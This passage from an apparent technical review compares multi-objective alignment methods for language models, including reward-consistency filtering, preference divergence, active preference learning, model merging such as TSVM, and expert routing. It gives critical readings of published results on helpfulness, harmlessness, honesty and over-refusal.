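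The judges aren't fully independent of the training data. GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's ratings, and GPT-4o judged the models that Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained on those ratings. Chen and colleagues computed their helpfulness and harmlessness curves using scoring models supplied with BeaverTails, their training dataset.

RACO did less consistently well when GPT-5.1, a more independent judge, was used. Its win rates against its two baselines ranged from about 43% to 79%, and several were below 50%. The percentages are consistent with 166 comparisons per test, which would give a margin of error of about 8 points, and about half of the win rates are within 8 points of 50%. The judge's instructions gave priority to harmlessness, which counts against a method that gives up a little harmlessness for a large gain in helpfulness. RACO may well improve on a weighted loss, but none of these methods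 has yet shown a clear gain with both equal tuning and an independent judge. Few of the experiments use models above 8 billion parameters, and none uses a model above 13 billion, so there is no direct evidence about the largest models.

### Which experiments measure honesty

Most of these methods have had little or no testing on honesty. Safe RLHF has a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm but no separate term for honesty, so if labellers prefer a confident made-up answer to an admission of ignorance, nothing in the method counters that preference. Chen and colleagues measured whether summaries were faithful to the original post, which is only a narrow part of honesty. Lou and colleagues trained a model for correctness as one of four objectives from HelpSteer2, and SPO beat sequential DPO on correctness in 55.3% of comparisons.

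Vári-Kakas and colleagues measured honesty and truthfulness directly, but the judge rated nearly half of Gemma's honesty comparisons as ties. They think this is partly because many creative prompts contain no factual claims to check. Training on honesty pairs also didn't stop the models from making things up. When asked about the 1932 Lindbergh kidnapping, a model trained with one version of MGDA cited DNA evidence, although DNA testing wasn't developed until decades after the case.

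Only Lin and colleagues, in *OrthAlign*, report scores for harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness together. Their method trains on one objective at a time and tries to keep the updates in separate directions. They report average gains of 5.30% in harmlessness, 3.25% in helpfulness and 4.47% in truthfulness over the strongest baselines, though their truthfulness pairs may also reward general helpfulness.

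## Selecting data and merging separately trained models

Developers can also address interference without changing the loss. Before training, they can discard preference pairs on which the objectives disagree. After training, they can merge models that each learned a different objective. Discarding conflicting pairs protects harmlessness but can lose much of the gain in helpfulness. Merging outperforms training on mixed data less often than the main study of merging claims.

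### Pairs that satisfy every objective

Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, propose a test for each pair. A pair is reward-consistent if the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one under every objective's reward model:

$$r_j(x,y_w) > r_j(x,y_l) \quad \text{for every objective } j$$

About 60% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 fail this test for helpfulness and harmlessness. The test needs only a reward model for each objective, whereas filtering by attribution, as in the OLMo 2 experiment, starts from a behaviour that someone has already noticed.

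For losses such as MODPO and SPO, Xu and colleagues prove that a pair is reward-consistent if and only if $\langle G_1, \Delta G_2\rangle \ge 0$, where $G_1$ is the pair's gradient when the loss counts only the first objective and $\Delta G_2$ is the change in that gradient when the loss also counts the second. The second objective changes only the size of a pair's gradient, as explained earlier for MODPO, so $\Delta G_2$ points in the same direction as $G_1$ if both objectives favour the chosen response and in the opposite direction if they disagree.

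The proof covers one pair at a time, so it can't guarantee that training on consistent pairs improves every objective. The test also can't detect interference between pairs with different prompts, as in HH-RLHF.

To test the idea, the team trained a Llama 3 model for harmlessness, then continued training it on different subsets of UltraFeedback's helpfulness pairs. Each resulting model's win rate is measured against the model before any preference training.

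| Helpfulness pairs in the second stage | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Inconsistent only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent only | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Training on consistent pairs preserved harmlessness but produced only about a fifth of the gain in helpfulness, and the model remained less helpful than it was before any preference training. Xu and colleagues suspect that the subset was too small. They didn't train on a random subset of the same size, so dilution could explain much of the shortfall. The first two rows match the figures Huang and colleagues published for the same order of training, so the two papers probably share these runs and don't independently confirm each other.

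### Generating new consistent pairs

To recover the lost helpfulness, Xu and colleagues generate new pairs. For each prompt, a model writes eight responses, and reward models score these along with the original two. They then discard every inconsistent pair and keep the remaining pair with the largest difference in reward.

When training for both objectives at once, the average of the harmless-response rate and the helpfulness win rate rose from 63.60% with the original pairs to 86.67% with the paper's method, the 23.07-point gain that the paper highlights. A control that also generated new responses and picked pairs by average reward, but did not require consistency, reached 82.04%, so about four-fifths of the gain came from the new responses and labels. Adding the consistency test raised the harmless-response rate from 94.0% to 96.3% and the win rate from 70.1% to 77.0%.

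The harmlessness results come from AdvBench, whose requests are fairly easy to recognise as harmful. On WildJailbreak, a harder set, 66.5% of the responses were harmless, compared with 53.5% for the control. The paper doesn't test over-refusal, though a model that often refused ordinary requests would be unlikely to win 77% of comparisons on helpfulness. A version with truthfulness as a third objective scored 68.9% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, compared with 66.2% for the control and 57.0% for the original data.

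Xu and colleagues also added some mildly inconsistent pairs back to the data for sequential training. With none, 84.4% of responses were harmless and the win rate was 71.1%. With 10%, the figures were 82.1% and 73.0%, and with 20% they were 75.0% and 74.3%. Adding more of these pairs raised the win rate but made fewer responses harmless, so their share acts much like a weight on helpfulness.

### Measuring conflict across a dataset

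An earlier measure does include effects between pairs. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, first train a reward model on a whole dataset and record its accuracy $u_s$ on each objective $s$. They then make a copy for each objective $i$, train it further on that objective's pairs alone, and record the new accuracies $\bar u_{i,s}$. The conflict score is the average squared loss on the other objectives:

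$$\text{ADC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s\neq i} \big(\min\{\bar u_{i,s} - u_s,\, 0\}\big)^2$$

The minimum sets any gain to zero, so positive transfer can't cancel out interference. HH-RLHF scores 85.0 and UltraFeedback 67.2. If accuracy is in percentage points, the square roots give typical losses of about 9 and 8 points. This approach requires training several reward models, and it doesn't identify which pairs cause the interference.

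Wu and colleagues also built a dataset, Hummer, that scores only 14.4. GPT-4 identified 37 qualities that distinguished responses in a sample of UltraFeedback, then reduced them to six that conflict as little as possible: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. Because the six include neither harmlessness nor honesty, the low score is little evidence that better data could remove the conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness.

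Further training on the empathy pairs lowered the reward model's jailbreak rate from 46.6% to 34.9%. So training on empathetic pairs doesn't always weaken safety, at least in a model that only scores responses.

### Ranking pairs by disagreement

Reward consistency rejects a pair if even one objective disagrees with the label. Preference divergence, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single*, introduced, adds up the objectives' opinions instead. If a pair's label came from objective $k$, its divergence is

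$$\text{PD} = -\sum_{k'\neq k} \big[r_{k'}(x,y_w) - r_{k'}(x,y_l)\big]$$

with each difference scaled and limited to the range from −1 to 1. The method keeps the pairs with the most negative values. Suppose three other objectives give differences of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.3. The divergence is −1.4, so the method would probably keep the pair, although it isn't reward-consistent.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using UltraFeedback's labels for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. In the version of the data with the most conflict, 30% of the labels disagreed with an overall judgment of the two responses. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 on general prompts, adjusted for response length.

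| Training pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 14.0% |
| All pairs | 16.4% |
| Random 30% | 18.8% |
| The 30% with the most conflict | 12.5% |
| The 30% with the most agreement | 24.7% |

The model trained on the pairs with the most conflict did worse than the model with no preference training. The random subset is a control that the reward-consistency experiment lacked, and it rules out the smaller number of pairs as the cause.

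But "conflict" has a narrow meaning here. Each pair contains the response with the best average rating and another chosen at random, and the label is based on a single quality. From a conflicting label, the model therefore learns to prefer a response that is worse overall. Removing such pairs is more like correcting mistakes than resolving a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, which the experiment didn't test.

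Much of the improvement also came from a correction for reward models' bias towards long responses. Without the correction, selection by divergence reached 22.1%, about the same as selection with one general-purpose reward model (21.8%).

### Conflicts worth keeping

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that discarding every conflicting pair wastes useful information. Its method, OGC-DPO, chooses which pairs to label, and for which objective, when labels are expensive. Let $q$ be the policy's probability that the first response is better, and $p_k$ the estimated probability that a labeller for objective $k$ would prefer that response. The expected size of the DPO update is proportional to $|q - p_k|$, and the method favours large updates in directions that earlier labels for that objective haven't covered.

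If $p_{\text{help}}$ is 0.9 and $p_{\text{harm}}$ is 0.2, any value of $q$ differs from at least one of them by 0.35 or more, so at least one label would still change the policy. When the objectives agree on a pair, the policy can match both, and the pair then stops changing it.

Conflicting pairs therefore keep producing updates, but the updates may not help. If $q$ is 0.55, the two labels push the policy equally hard in opposite directions, so they cancel out when weighted equally.

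Better evidence comes from the experiments, in which Vu and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, using 1,800 labels in each run. They compared OGC-DPO with a version that used the same number of labels but only on pairs without conflict. Excluding conflicts lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The largest drops were for two of the models on PKU-SafeRLHF, the only dataset with a harmlessness objective. On that dataset, 50% to 60% of the pairs that OGC-DPO selected involved a conflict.

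However, an average reward can rise while harmlessness falls, and the same reward models produced both the labels and the final scores. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether keeping conflicts in the data left the models equally safe.

The paper distinguishes informative conflicts from uninformative ones with examples like these. The last two columns give the first response's score minus the second's.

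| Request | First response | Second response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a better phishing site | Refuses, offers help with a legitimate site | Refuses, warns of legal consequences | +16.9 | −6.2 |
| Give a senator's home address | Supplies an address | Declines | +10.1 | −45.4 |
| Manipulate people's emotions | Refuses | Refuses in other words | +2.0 | −2.6 |

The manipulation example is uninformative because the responses differ only in wording. The phishing example is the most useful of the three for a developer who wants fewer blunt refusals, but a reward-consistency filter would remove it. The scoring model rates both phishing responses as safe, giving them positive harmlessness scores. A filter could keep such pairs by counting a conflict with harmlessness only when at least one response is unsafe, much as safety-first DPO does. Vu and colleagues didn't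 remove each type of conflict separately, so it is unproven that the informative conflicts account for the benefit.

The number of labels per pair may explain why these results differ from those of Xu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. In their experiments, each original pair had one label, so if a helpfulness label favours the more harmful response, the pair has no harmlessness label to counter it. OGC-DPO can obtain a harmlessness label for the same pair, and it combines the objectives' gradients with RACO's rule. Filtering out conflicts therefore seems most suitable for datasets with one label per pair, and least suitable for those where each pair has a label for every objective.

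### Averaging parameters

Merging avoids mixing the pairs at all. Rewarded soups, the 2023 method behind the Reward Soup baseline mentioned earlier, takes a weighted average of policies trained separately from the same starting model:

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\theta^i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

As with preference vectors, changing the weights $w_i$ requires no further training, so two training runs are enough to trace a trade-off curve, whereas mixing the data would require a new run for each point.

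Averaging can also weaken what each model learned. When two models are averaged equally, a 0.4 increase in a parameter from helpfulness training cancels a 0.4 decrease from harmlessness training. If only helpfulness training changed the parameter, the merged model keeps half of the change.

Task singular vector merging (TSVM) tries to separate the changes before adding them. It works on one layer at a time.

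1. Subtract the starting model's weight matrix from each trained model's to get a change matrix, $\Delta^{(i)}$.
2. Factor each change matrix with a singular value decomposition, $\Delta^{(i)} = U^{(i)}S^{(i)}V^{(i)\top}$. This splits the change into simple parts, each with an input direction that triggers it (a column of $V$), an output direction that it adds (a column of $U$) and a strength (an entry of $S$).
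3. Keep only the strongest parts for each objective.
4. Collect the input directions from all the objectives and replace them with the closest set of directions at right angles to one another. Do the same with the output directions.
5. Rebuild the change matrices from the new directions and add them to the starting weights.

Suppose each objective has one part, and the input directions for helpfulness and harmlessness are 60° apart. An input that triggers one change will partly trigger the other. TSVM turns each direction outwards by 15°, making them perpendicular, so an input along one direction no longer triggers the other direction's change. This reduces accidental overlap, but it can't determine what the model should do when the objectives conflict on the same prompt.

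### What each kind of pair did to Llama 3

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison of merging and mixing. They sorted ten preference datasets into five groups by the objectives the labels served, and used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3 Instruct (8 billion parameters) on each group. They measured safety with Salad-Bench, over-refusal with OR-Bench and honesty with HaluEval-Wild, which tests for invented claims. Higher scores are better on all three, so a higher OR-Bench score means fewer false refusals.

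| Training pairs | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.16 | 26.97 | 53.50 |
| Helpfulness | 89.83 | 42.06 | 55.00 |
| Honesty | 92.18 | 21.95 | 54.67 |
| Harmlessness | 92.36 | 27.92 | 53.33 |
| Helpfulness and honesty | 90.86 | 39.80 | 56.00 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 90.27 | 58.86 | 54.50 |

Honesty pairs raised the honesty score slightly less than helpfulness pairs did, although the difference is small enough to be chance. Their clearer effect was to make the model refuse harmless requests more often. This effect was stronger in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, whose OR-Bench score fell from 74.68 to 60.82 after honesty training, while its Salad-Bench score rose from 78.07 to 83.98. Honesty pairs seem to have made both models more cautious in general.

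In Yang and colleagues' experiments, honesty training made models safer but more prone to over-refusal. Their harmlessness score averages Salad-Bench and OR-Bench, and honesty training lowered only the OR-Bench half. They conclude that honesty and harmlessness training weaken each other, but it is misleading to call this result a loss of harmlessness. Harmlessness training lowered Llama's honesty score by a negligible 0.17 points, but it lowered Mistral's by 3.17.

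They also conclude that helpfulness training improves all three objectives, but Mistral's honesty score dropped from 62.17 to 60.60. The gain in harmlessness again came from OR-Bench, since Salad-Bench scores fell in both models.

### Merging compared with mixing

Yang and colleagues then compared 12 ways of merging the five Llama models with three ways of mixing their data. The best mixture used the conflict measure from *Hummer* to select pairs. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the published average of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. DELLA-TIES discards many of the parameter changes before merging.

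| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 58.79 | 53.50 | 91.16 | 26.97 | 57.12 |
| Best mixture | 60.35 | 55.60 | 92.10 | 50.11 | 63.05 |
| Equal weight average | 59.63 | 57.78 | 91.72 | 41.48 | 61.34 |
| Rewarded soup | 59.93 | 57.55 | 90.86 | 50.08 | 62.65 |
| DELLA-TIES | 57.99 | 54.00 | 87.95 | 70.02 | 63.57 |
| TSVM | 59.30 | 56.20 | 89.43 | 67.76 | 64.70 |

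The paper claims that merging is consistently better than mixing, but only three of the 12 merges average higher than the best mixture. Eight of the 12 score below the model trained only on helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, which averages 62.80. On Mistral, three of 12 merges again beat the best mixture, and TSVM leads it by only 0.63 points.

The published average for the best mixture, 63.05, seems too high, because its individual test scores average about 62.25. With that correction, six of the 12 Llama merges score higher than the best mixture. This is a better result for merging, but still not a consistent advantage. Comparing the best of 12 merges with the best of three mixtures also gives merging more chances to win by luck.

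OR-Bench accounts for much of the spread. The Llama merges range from 28.29 to 70.02 on it, but only from 87.95 to 92.16 on Salad-Bench. If Salad-Bench alone is used to measure harmlessness, TSVM averages 68.31, below both the best mixture (69.25) and the equal weight average (69.71). TSVM's lead therefore depends on counting fewer false refusals as better harmlessness. TSVM made the model more willing to answer but somewhat less safe, and whether that is an improvement depends on the developer's priorities.

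Yang and colleagues raised TSVM's average to 65.51 for Llama and 62.30 for Mistral by adjusting the strength of each model's changes and the number of parts kept in each layer. They also compared merging with sequential DPO on three of the groups. TSVM and the final sequential model scored nearly the same, averaging 64.91 and 64.34.

Xu and colleagues' experiments provide an outside check because they include both a weight average of DPO models and a model trained on the mixed pairs.

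| Model and method | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, averaged | 60.4% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3, mixed | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| Mistral 7B, averaged | 37.9% | 71.1% |
| Mistral 7B, mixed | 48.7% | 73.0% |

Averaging made the Llama model safer but less helpful than mixing did. On Mistral, mixing was better on both objectives. The stronger case for merging is that a developer can try many weightings without retraining. These comparisons used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and did not test whether larger models merge more successfully.

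### Routing between experts

A developer can also keep the separately trained models and combine them differently for each request. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead*, do this with a system called AlignX. They fine-tune a model separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, using supervised examples and a system prompt that emphasises the objective. A router then weights each resulting "expert" by its estimated relevance to the user's request. The system adjusts these weights according to patterns in the experts' activations and blends their outputs.

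Routing should help most when interference spreads between unrelated prompts, because a question about wine stains can be answered without the harmlessness expert. A borderline request needs both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the system still has to combine them.

The paper highlights a 171.5% increase in win rate and a 110.1% increase in truthful, informative answers for the fine-tuning stage alone, compared with H³Fusion, an earlier system of combined experts. The next table gives results for the complete systems on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and for AlignX's harmlessness fine-tuning alone. TrinityX is an earlier system by the same three researchers.

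| System | Helpfulness win rate | Unsafe responses | Truthfulness × informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| H³Fusion | 80.00% | 28.80% | 41.73% |
| TrinityX | 96.75% | 30.03% | 98.66% |
| AlignX | 91.15% | 29.35% | 91.10% |
| AlignX, harmlessness only | 80.20% | 23.25% | 76.85% |

AlignX was less helpful and less truthful than TrinityX, and only slightly safer. It also gave more unsafe responses than a model with only its harmlessness fine-tuning, so routing didn't prevent the other objectives from weakening safety. The honesty scores are weak evidence of honesty on unfamiliar questions because they come from one half of TruthfulQA after training on the other half. Kashyap and colleagues didn't compare AlignX with a single model trained on all three datasets, so their results don't show whether routing works better than mixing.
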